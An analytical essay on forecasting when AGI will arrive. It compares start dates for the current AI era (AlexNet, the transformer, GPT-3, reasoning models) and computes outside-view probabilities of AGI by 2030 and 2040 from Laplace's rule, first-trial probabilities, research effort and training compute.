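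Dating the era from 2017 is attractive because today's general-purpose models are based on the transformer, introduced that year, and their design has not changed much since. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms don't look very different.

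An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports the same conclusion. They trained small models on many combinations of published recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Six years of better recipes reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, while better data reduced it by a factor of 12. All the recipes used transformers. Patel and Han warn that small models may understate the value of the newer recipes, because much of their benefit came from making very large training runs feasible.

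LeCun and Marcus doubt that this line of work leads to AGI, and according to Astral Codex Ten, they usually identify the transformer as the step where the field went wrong. If they are right, researchers will have to change course to reach AGI. The regime that began in 2017 would then end without it, though a broader deep learning regime might continue.

#### How much the transformer contributed

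The main case against 2017 is that the transformer may only have reduced the computation deep learning needs. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a standard recurrent design of the preceding years) at a range of small sizes. They then worked out how much more computation the LSTMs needed for the same performance.

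The gap widened with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer at one level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and extending it to those of 2023 gives 352. On this estimate, the change of architecture accounts for 72%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. Most of the smaller changes they tested, such as new activation functions, each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

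They also report that a series of ever larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no efficiency growth when measured against a plain transformer. Much of the apparent progress after 2017 may therefore have come from one invention, the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of training runs, rather than from a steady stream of inventions.

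That is a substantial point in favour of 2017, but it doesn't show that earlier researchers lacked something necessary. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows 352-fold in a little over four years, so an LSTM trained with 2023 resources would perform roughly as well as a transformer trained with 2019 resources. Researchers without the transformer would have fallen several years behind, and further behind as scale increased. But they would still have made progress, and their failures would still have been some evidence of how hard AGI is to build. They also had alternatives such as convolutions, which the best earlier ensemble in the table used and which, like transformers, let a GPU process all the words of a sentence at once.

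The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest LSTM in the experiment had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the results, calls extrapolating over five orders of magnitude heroic. Gundlach and colleagues add that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their experiment also does not account for differences in data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than recipes among transformers. A forecaster could reasonably believe that the transformer saved two years or ten years.

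Inputs show no general break in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used by ordinary systems kept growing at the same rate, and that a separate group of much larger systems had already appeared in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Language models are a partial exception. An earlier study by Sevilla and others found that the models' parameter counts began doubling every four to eight months sometime between 2016 and 2018.

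It is also hard to see how anyone could have picked 2017 without hindsight. Vaswani and colleagues had built a better translation model that took less compute to train, and they also tested it on the grammatical analysis of English sentences. Gundlach and colleagues explain that such a change is hard to recognise early if its benefit grows with scale, because the benefit looks modest in small experiments.

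### 2020: scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI published two results in 2020 that support choosing that year, a set of formulas in January and a language model in May. The formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and used a quantity called the loss to measure how well each predicted text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

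The loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, of the amount of training data and of the training compute. With ample data and full training, a model with N parameters has a loss of about

**L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076**

Doubling N cuts the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is 0.95. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. Under the formula, that increase multiplies the loss by 0.70, from about 2.3 to 1.6, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 10% to 20%. Real models do somewhat worse because their data and training are limited.

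The exponent for compute is smaller still, at 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The returns were poor but regular enough to plan around. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end, although they knew the trends would have to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends treating such a law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

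GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as the biggest model behind the formulas. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, built it to test whether size would also improve a model's ability to pick up new tasks from its input. Researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 a short instruction, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, without changing its parameters.

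GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was a record for systems that answer without looking anything up, including those trained for the task. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 81.5 with no examples, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and write news stories that readers struggled to tell from human ones. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another.

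For an AGI forecast, the range of tasks a system can attempt matters more than its score on any one of them. AlexNet and the first transformers each did a narrow job, whereas a single GPT-3 model could attempt dozens of tasks that nobody had trained it for. A collection of separate systems could also meet Davidson's definition of AGI, but covering virtually every cognitive task would take a very large number of specialised programs. GPT-3 made a single general system look like a plausible alternative. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions and found that the benefit of including examples in the input tended to grow with model size.

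Choosing 2020 also depends less on hindsight than choosing 2012 or 2017. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they expected larger models to do better, and GPT-3 tested this within months. A forecaster in the middle of 2020 could have chosen that year because returns to scale were now measurable, and that reason would have held even if progress had then stopped. But the same reason could also have supported an earlier date, since Sevilla and colleagues list work on the relationship between scale and performance from 2017.

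#### The Chinchilla correction

The formulas recommended too little training data for large models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, largely regardless of size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

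DeepMind tested the new rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

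Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the small size of most of the earlier models and partly to a training schedule that did not fit the length of each run. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also point out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and questioned its confidence intervals.

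Developers have since deliberately departed from the Chinchilla rule because a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that the most advanced models are trained up to 100 times past the point the rule recommends.

None of this weakens the case for 2020 much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute at 2023 scale, far less than the gain they attribute to the transformer. Loss remained predictable, but the advice on how to allocate a given compute budget changed. A deeper limitation is that the scaling laws predict loss, and nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to AGI.

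#### Scaling before 2020

A more damaging objection to a 2020 start date is that no particular ingredient was missing before then. Brown and colleagues describe their method as GPT-2's with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, data and training. Transformer language models had already grown from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion by early 2020, so GPT-3's tenfold increase continued this rapid growth.

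Assessments from 2021 differ on how large a step GPT-3 was from GPT-2. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says that GPT-2 mostly could not learn from a few examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of a discussion among researchers, calls the two models functionally similar. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came only from more parameters and data. These accounts are compatible. If some abilities appear only in large models, failure with small ones is weaker evidence, but that is a reason to discount the earlier years gradually.

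Computing power was not the obstacle either. By a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. At least one company could therefore have afforded a training run of nearly that size three years earlier. The main obstacle was that researchers didn't know a language model would be worth the expense. When researchers have the means to succeed but don't know how to use them, their failure is some evidence that the problem is difficult.

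Sevilla and colleagues also report no new trend in training compute around GPT-3's release in 2020. The compute used to train the largest systems doubled about every ten months from late 2015 to early 2022.

### Reasoning models and other rival dates

For some years after GPT-3, developers mostly scaled up models and data, which is how *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) describes 2022 to 2024. They then shifted their emphasis to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. At the end of 2024, Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, described a new dominant narrative in which scaling up models was dead and scaling up the computation used for each answer had replaced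 it.

It was premature, or at least unproven, to say that the returns from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, were exhausted. In May 2025 Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* still listed this as an open question. But by September 2026 Patel and Han attributed so many of the previous two years' gains to reinforcement learning that they considered the pace of pretraining a secondary question for overall AI progress.

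This gives 2024 about as good a claim as 2020. The change of method was arguably greater in 2024, because GPT-3 had only scaled up an existing method. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But 2024 can also be treated as a continuation, because reinforcement learning depended on capable pretrained models. Millidge explains that it started to work partly because those models had become good enough to solve some problems by themselves, which gave it successes to reinforce. On that view, the pretraining of the preceding years was an earlier stage of the same project. A sharp rise in spending on reinforcement learning could also be temporary, and Redwood Research expected that progress might slow once that spending had caught up with the available compute.

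Patel and Han call 2019 to 2024 "the era of pretraining", which would make GPT-2 the start. That is a fair choice for anyone who values the method over the results. GPT-2 already attempted tasks from instructions in its input, although it scored only 4% on one set of questions. Astral Codex Ten lists 2022, the year of ChatGPT, for chatbots and for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This made language models much more useful to the public, but it's difficult to argue that AGI was out of reach without it. For anyone who cares mainly about scale, late 2015 is a better date than 2020, because AlphaGo began the run of very large systems then.

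The length of this list is a problem for late start dates. Astral Codex Ten's landmarks since 2010 are seven, five and two years apart. A forecaster who restarted the count at each of them would never have recorded more than seven failures, however long AGI took to arrive. Each restart may have seemed reasonable at the time, but each of the earlier ones was followed by another landmark before AGI. This is a reason to assign a lower first-trial probability after a restart in 2020 or 2024.

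### The three dates against the four tests

On these tests, the early 2010s are the strongest of the three candidate start dates, mainly because the growth rate of compute changed around then. A start date of 2010 fits that change at least as well as 2012 does.

| Test | 2012: AlexNet | 2017: the transformer | 2020: GPT-3 and the scaling laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts lacked something necessary | Partly. Neural networks lacked data and computing power, but the shortage eased gradually and continued after 2012. | Weakly. Older networks needed much more compute, which probably meant delay and not certain failure. | Weakly. The method existed in 2019, and nearly enough compute in 2017. |
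| Later work continues in the same line | Yes. Even some prominent critics of language models expect deep learning to play a part in AGI. | Yes so far, though the line would end if AGI needs a different design. | Partly. Many gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning, which builds on pretrained models. |
| The growth of inputs changed at the date | Yes, although the change fits 2010 equally well. | Not in general. The size of language models began to grow faster at around this time. | No. The largest systems had been on the same trend since late 2015. |
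| Someone could state the date without referring to later success | Partly. The growth of compute can define a date in the early 2010s, but AlexNet's prominence owes a lot to what followed. | No. The evidence at the time was mostly about translation. | Mostly. Researchers had measured the returns to scale before GPT-3 appeared, though related work dates from 2017. |

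## The probability of AGI by 2030 and 2040 under each date

At the end of 2026, the number of years without AGI is 70 if the count starts in 1956, 14 if it starts in 2012, 9 if it starts in 2017 and 6 if it starts in 2020. Each count begins with the first full year after the start date, so the one from 2012 covers 2013 to 2026. Four years remain to the end of 2030 and fourteen to the end of 2040. With one virtual success, the forecaster only has to add a first-trial probability.

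### One case line by line

A forecaster who starts in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/20 initially gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 19 years, by the end of 2031.

- Fourteen failures lower the yearly chance from 1/20 to 1/(20 + 14), or 1/34. That is the chance of AGI in 2027, about 2.9%.
- The chance that 2027 passes without AGI is therefore 33/34.
- If it does, the record stands at fifteen failures. The chance of AGI in 2028 is 1/35, and the chance of another failure is 34/35.
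- The chances of failure in 2029 and 2030 are 35/36 and 36/37. Multiplying all four gives 33/37, or 0.892, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 10.8%.
- The fractions continue in the same way to 46/47 for 2040. All fourteen multiply to 33/47, or 0.702, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 29.8%.

The general formula, m/(N − 1 + n + m), gives the same answer in one step: 14/(19 + 14 + 14) = 14/47.

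### Results for each start date

Each cell below shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 on the left and by the end of 2040 on the right.

| First-trial probability | 1956 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 5% / 16% | 21% / 48% | 29% / 58% | 36% / 67% |
| 1/20 | 4% / 14% | 11% / 30% | 13% / 33% | 14% / 36% |
| 1/50 | 3.3% / 10.5% | 6.0% / 18.2% | 6.5% / 19.4% | 6.8% / 20.3% |
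| 1/100 | 2.3% / 7.7% | 3.4% / 11.0% | 3.6% / 11.5% | 3.7% / 11.8% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% / 3.7% | 1.3% / 4.3% | 1.3% / 4.3% | 1.3% / 4.4% |

The start date changes the forecast a lot in the top row but very little in the bottom one. Moving it from 2012 to 2020 removes eight failures from the record. Under Laplace's rule, this reduces the denominator for 2040 from 29 to 21 and adds 18 percentage points to the forecast. The same move adds 6 points with a first-trial probability of 1/20, 2 points with 1/50, and 0.7 points with 1/100, where the denominator falls from 127 to 119.

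Changing the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/20 reduces the denominator by 80 whatever the start date. For the three recent dates, that roughly triples the chance of AGI by 2040. If two people both use 1/100, but one dates the era from AlexNet and the other from GPT-3, their estimates differ by less than one percentage point. If they choose the same date, but one uses 1/20 and the other 1/100, their estimates differ by about 20 points.

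Choosing any of the recent dates over 1956 has a larger effect than choosing among them, because it removes at least 56 failures (years without AGI). With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the probability of AGI by 2040 from 7.7% to 11.0%. Later start dates can add little more, since even a regime that began on the last day of 2026, with no failures, would give 14/113, or 12.4%.

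The time-invariant rule that Sevilla and Erdil recommend needs no first-trial probability and gives slightly higher figures than Laplace's rule. With a 2012 start, it gives a 22% probability of AGI by 2030 and 50% by 2040. The figures are 31% and 61% with a 2017 start, and 40% and 70% with a 2020 start. Sevilla and Erdil's warning about short records applies to all three dates, and most strongly to 2020.

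For comparison, Epoch AI reports Davidson's overall forecast, made at the end of 2020, as about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050. That forecast relies mostly on a 1956 start, but it also averages over trials defined by research effort and computing power, which raise the probabilities.

### How far to trust the high figures

The high probabilities in the top row are sensitive to the assumption of one virtual success. The Jeffreys prior, a well-known alternative to Laplace's rule, has the same first-trial probability of 1/2 but uses half a virtual success, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range. Using half a virtual success lowers the chance of AGI by 2040 from 67% to 44% for a 2020 start and from 48% to 29% for a 2012 start. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 2020 start, the same change lowers the chance only from 11.8% to 10.7%.

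Laplace's rule also puts much of its probability into the next few years. With a 2020 start date, it gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving in 2027 alone. More than half of the 67% chance by 2040 falls between 2027 and 2030, the first four of the fourteen years. No row of the table can represent the view that AGI is likely by 2040 but unlikely by 2030, because the yearly chance can only fall as failures accumulate. Davidson similarly argues that someone confident of success by a certain time should use a different distribution, because fitting this one to that belief concentrates the probability near the start.

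He also warns that the method's near-term figures are too high because it doesn't account for how far current systems are from AGI. To correct this, he counts the years in which AGI seems out of the question as failures in advance. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

A forecaster at the end of 2026 who rules out AGI in 2027 and 2028 would roughly halve the 2030 figures. With a 2012 start and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 3.4% to 1.7%, and the chance by 2040 falls from 11.0% to 9.4%. Under Laplace's rule with a 2020 start, they fall from 36% to 18% and from 67% to 57%. This adjustment was easier to defend in 2021, when Davidson could cite running a company and conducting scientific research as tasks that AI systems were not close to doing as well as people. Ruling out even two years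 is harder to justify in late 2026, when the president of OpenAI thinks AGI is more or less here.

### A first-trial probability for a regime with a head start

The first-trial probability matters more than the start date, so the argument over late start dates is mostly about what that probability should be. A regime that begins in 2012 builds on decades of groundwork, so a probability above Davidson's range of 1/1000 to 1/100 seems reasonable. How far above is a matter of judgement, within some constraints.

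Davidson's supplement on the record of scientific fields, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes that took 78 years on average. Taken at face value, that suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Many of these projects began with very little knowledge. For example, physicists in 1895 didn't know of the electron, and it took until 1970 to complete the standard model of particle physics.

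Someone who believes AI was much further along in 2012 would look to the faster cases. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. If deep learning in 2012 was as far along as nuclear physics was in 1930, the median wait would be 15 years and the first-trial probability would be 1/16. This is about the best outside-view argument for a first-trial probability near 1/20.

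The case for 1/16 is not very good, because it relies on one of the quickest projects from a list that includes only successes. Davidson divided his own estimate by three to account for the failed projects missing from the list, and the same adjustment reduces 1/16 to 1/48. The supplement gives other reasons for caution that still apply with a late start date. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, and a goal that people set in advance may be harder to reach than something they discover while exploring freely.

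Davidson's upper limit of 1/130, based on the rarity of transformative inventions, also applies. A head start barely raises this limit, because past inventions that transformed work were rare even though they also followed long preparation. But the limit is uncertain because Davidson had only about two examples to count.

A forecaster who started in 1956 with a yearly chance of 1/100 would have reached 1/156 by the end of 2012 and 1/164 by the end of 2020. These are the break-even figures, at which restarting the count changes nothing. Restarting at 1/100 raises the yearly chance by a factor of about 1.6, and restarting at 1/20 raises it about eightfold. AlexNet's success in an image contest would have to be very strong evidence about AGI to justify an eightfold increase, and whatever evidence it provides comes from the content of AI research, which an outside view leaves out.

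Davidson argues against high first-trial probabilities partly because they make failure count too heavily towards AGI being impossible. This argument is weaker with a late start. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/20 otherwise. With a 1956 start, the chance of impossibility would have reached 52% by 2020, which Davidson considers far too much. With a 2012 start, it would be only 30% by the end of 2026.

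The argument still counts against Laplace's rule. With a 2012 start and the same 20% allowance for AGI being impossible, fourteen failures raise the chance of impossibility to 79%. The allowance therefore lowers the chance of AGI by 2040 from 48% to 10%. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, it lowers that chance only from 30% to 21%. A forecaster who allows for impossibility thus gets a higher forecast from the lower first-trial probability. Davidson noticed the same reversal for a 1956 start.

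The first-trial probability could also be set too low. In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forum post announcing Davidson's study, Nuño Sempere suspected that Davidson had counted the failures twice, since people know that AGI is highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, and a low first-trial probability may therefore already include those years. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all labour, but he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too conservative.

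This mistake is even easier to make with a late start. A forecaster might restart the count in 2012 on the grounds that earlier failures are uninformative, then choose a first-trial probability of 1/300 because AI has always been harder than people hoped. That choice relies on the failures the forecaster had excluded. Anyone who believes that the years before 2012 are uninformative has to choose the first-trial probability as if they did not know how those years went.

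Sempere also defended Laplace's rule by pointing to the optimism at Dartmouth, where the organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Davidson accepted this as some reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not one as high as 1/2. It seems a rather weak reason, because the Dartmouth group's hopes proved badly wrong and people who start a new approach usually expect the most from it.

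For a recent start date, a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50 looks defensible. In the table, this range gives a 3% to 7% chance of AGI by 2030 and an 11% to 20% chance by 2040. A value of 1/20 is not absurd, but it needs support from evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. That evidence may well be good, but someone who uses it to choose the first-trial probability can't use it again to adjust the result.

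### The view from the end of 2020

A forecaster making the same calculation at the end of 2020 would have counted 64 failures from 1956, eight from 2012, three from 2017 and none from 2020. The formula would have given these chances of AGI by the end of 2026.

| Start date | Laplace's rule | 1/20 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 8% | 7% | 3.6% |
| 2012 | 40% | 18% | 5.3% |
| 2017 | 60% | 21% | 5.6% |
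| 2020 | 86% | 24% | 5.7% |

AGI did not arrive. Laplace's rule with a 2020 start gave this outcome a one-in-seven chance, so the forecast missed badly but was not refuted. The outcome barely counts against the 40% forecast from 2012, which implied a 60% chance that AGI would not arrive. The three late-start forecasts are not three separate tests, because the same outcome decided all of them.

Suppose that at the end of 2020 a forecaster gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a first-trial probability of 1/100, with the same start date for both. Six years without AGI would lower the weight on Laplace's rule from 50% to 39% for a 2012 start, to 30% for 2017 and to 13% for 2020. The drop to 13% is substantial evidence against combining Laplace's rule with a very recent start date, and it is consistent with Davidson's objection that the rule is too optimistic in the early years.

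The 86% also depends partly on the arbitrary choice to count in years. If each trial were a month, Laplace's rule would have given a 99% chance of AGI within six years of a 2020 start. If the whole six years were one trial, it would have given 50%. The time-invariant rule does no better, because with no time elapsed it gives a 100% chance of success within any period, even a day.

Sempere argued that the choice of time unit stops mattering after a while, which is correct for a 1956 start. Davidson answered that it stops mattering only once so much time has passed that, under Laplace's rule, AGI would very probably have arrived already. For a 2012 start, eight years without AGI had already removed most of the effect of this choice, and counting in months instead of years raises the forecast only from 40% to 43%.

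The fact that AGI has not arrived helps much less in choosing between 1/20 and 1/100, and the forecast for 2040 depends mostly on that choice. A forecaster who was evenly split between them at the end of 2020, with a 2020 start, should now give 45% to 1/20 and 55% to 1/100. The odds would reach three to one in favour of 1/100 only after about 90 years of failure. By then the yearly chances would be 1/110 and 1/190, so the choice would matter much less.

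The six years without AGI don't favour a first-trial probability of 1/100 either, because non-arrival was more likely under 1/1000 and certain if AGI is impossible. Someone who holds 1/100 also can't use non-arrival to choose a start date, because all four dates gave AGI a 3.6% to 5.7% chance of arriving in those years.

Sempere pointed out that if AGI had arrived early and killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone alive to look back will therefore always find that this hasn't happened, so the absence of AGI is weaker evidence than it seems. This applies only to scenarios in which AGI kills everyone. Sempere added that if AGI had arrived and been beneficial, people might not be working out how likely it had been. But they would still know that it had arrived, and anyone who checked a forecast from 2020 would count it as a success.

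A larger limitation is that the calculation takes into account only whether AGI has arrived. Under Laplace's rule with a 2020 start, the chance of AGI in the next year fell from 1/2 at the end of 2020 to 1/8 at the end of 2026. It would have fallen by the same amount if researchers had learned nothing in those six years and no one had trained a model larger than GPT-3.

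## Counting compute or research effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a growing field. If AI research grew by 11% a year for six decades, researchers would do about 500 times as much work in the last year as in the first, yet the calculations so far count each year as one failure. Davidson therefore repeats his forecast with two other kinds of trial, one based on research effort and one on computing power. A late start date changes the forecast more with either of these than with years.

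### Researcher-years

In the research version, a trial is a 1% rise in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. Percentage steps avoid an odd result of the simpler method, which counts each researcher-year as one trial. A field that grows by 11% a year doubles its cumulative effort about every seven years, so once the record of failure is long, the next seven years would hold as many trials as the whole history before them. The formula would then put the chance of success in that time near one half, however long the field had already failed. Percentage steps also suit a forecaster who has no idea whether AGI needs ten thousand researcher-years or ten million, because every tenfold rise in the total contains the same number of trials.

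Davidson derives the same unit from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then

**dA/dt = δ L A^φ**

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new work. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative one means that ideas get harder to find. L is also the rate at which total researcher-years, R, accumulate. For φ below 1, A therefore grows roughly in proportion to R^(1/(1−φ)). If φ is 1/2, A grows as R², and a 1% rise in R raises A by 2%. Other values of φ give other percentages, but the percentage stays the same at every stage.

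The last step is to assume that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The condition that φ is below 1 has better support than this assumption. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. If φ had been 1, that rate would have risen.

Changing what counts as a trial requires a new first-trial probability. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson assumes that his calendar-year probabilities suit a field growing at that rate. AI has grown faster, so each year of AI research contains more trials. Davidson's central assumption is growth of 11% a year, at which one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years. His high assumption is 16%, at which it counts as about 3.5.

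With a 1956 start, this raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8% and his high estimate from 9% to 15%. Moving the start to 2000 raises the central estimate further, to 10%, and the high one to 25%. If he counts calendar years instead, the same change of date adds less than one percentage point to the central estimate and about three to the high one.

The difference follows from the formula. If each year is worth k typical years, the chance of success becomes km / (N − 1 + kn + km), which is the same as

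**m / ((N − 1)/k + n + m)**

Fast growth therefore works like a higher first-trial probability. In the high case, (N − 1)/k is 99/3.5, or 28, and the forecast behaves like a calendar-year one that began at 1/29 instead of 1/100. Someone who expected that much from each year should be quite surprised by 64 years of failure and lower the estimate a lot. Starting in 2000 undoes most of that reduction. (Using half a virtual success has the opposite effect and lowers the high estimate from 15% to 9%. When Davidson makes both changes, the late start has the larger effect.)

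With the same growth rates, these are the chances as of the end of 2026 that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2040.

| Inputs | 1956 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central: 1/300, 11% growth | 2.1% / 6.8% | 2.9% / 9.4% | 3.0% / 9.7% | 3.1% / 10.0% |
| High: 1/100, 16% growth | 3.9% / 12.5% | 8.7% / 25.0% | 9.7% / 27.4% | 10.5% / 29.1% |

The three recent start dates still give similar answers, but moving the start from 1956 to one of them now doubles the high estimate for 2040. The move clears the earlier record of failures but keeps the researcher-years already accumulated, because resetting that total to zero would make the first year of the new era an infinite percentage increase.

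The weak point is the estimate of how fast the number of AI researchers grows. Davidson found no direct count of them, and his substitutes, such as published papers and conference attendance, gave growth rates from 3% to 21% a year. Counting people has also become a worse measure of research effort, because AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three quantities, one of which is the share of AI research that AI performs. There is no agreed rate for converting that work into researcher-years.

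### Training compute and the brain

The computing version counts a trial whenever the largest amount of compute used to develop any AI system rises by 1%, so only record-breaking runs add trials. Davidson would have preferred to use the total compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

He sets the first-trial probability in two ways. One converts research effort into compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ImageNet result 44-fold in seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings. Cumulative researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He admits that this isn't strictly allowed in a forecast meant to ignore the details of AI research.

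The other way starts from the estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain. It leads to three quantities:

- Lifetime compute is what a brain performs in its first thirty years. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations.
- Evolution compute covers the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which a colleague of his put at 10⁴¹ operations.
- Brain debugging compute is two weeks of brain activity, or about 10²¹ operations. The reasoning is that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for a couple of weeks to find the faults.

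The "lifetime anchor" gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time the largest run reaches 10²⁴ operations, and counts failures from 1956. The "evolutionary anchor" gives it an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, and counts failures only from 10²¹, because the debugging hypothesis implies that nobody could have succeeded with less. Averaged over two assumptions about future spending, the lifetime anchor gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and the evolutionary anchor gives about 17%, even though it assumes AGI will probably need far more compute.

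Let H be the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the start and the point of even odds, T the number already covered without success, and t the number still to come. The chance of success is then t / (H + T + t). For the evolutionary anchor, H is 20 and T was 2.5 in 2020, since GPT-3 used about 300 times the debugging compute. The lifetime anchor starts from the compute $1 bought in 1956, a little under a million operations, so both H and T are about 18.

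Each step is therefore almost equally promising under the two anchors, but the lifetime anchor includes 18 orders of magnitude of failure and the evolutionary anchor includes 2.5. Starting the evolutionary anchor's count in 1956, with H still at 20, would lower its probability from 17% to about 11%. In Davidson's central calendar-year case, by contrast, the 64 failures are few compared with an N − 1 of 299, so removing some of them changes the result little.

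### From AlexNet to Grok 4

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of 2017, took about 2 × 10²³. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero at 300,000-fold, which means AlexNet took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The larger of the original transformer models took 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

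Davidson assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in a conservative case and $100 billion in an aggressive one, up from $4.6 million for GPT-3. He also expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold. The conservative case implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036, which Grok 4 nearly reached in 2025. At the prices he projected for 2025, a run of that size would have cost almost $2 billion. Even if prices fell several times faster than he expected, spending passed his conservative figure long before 2036. The aggressive case implies 6.5 × 10²⁹ operations, which training runs would reach about four and a half years after Grok 4 if compute grows fivefold a year.

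He gave slightly more weight to the conservative assumption, so his published compute results now look too low on this point. A forecaster in 2021 who used only the aggressive assumption would have estimated a 22% chance of AGI by 2036 under the evolutionary anchor.

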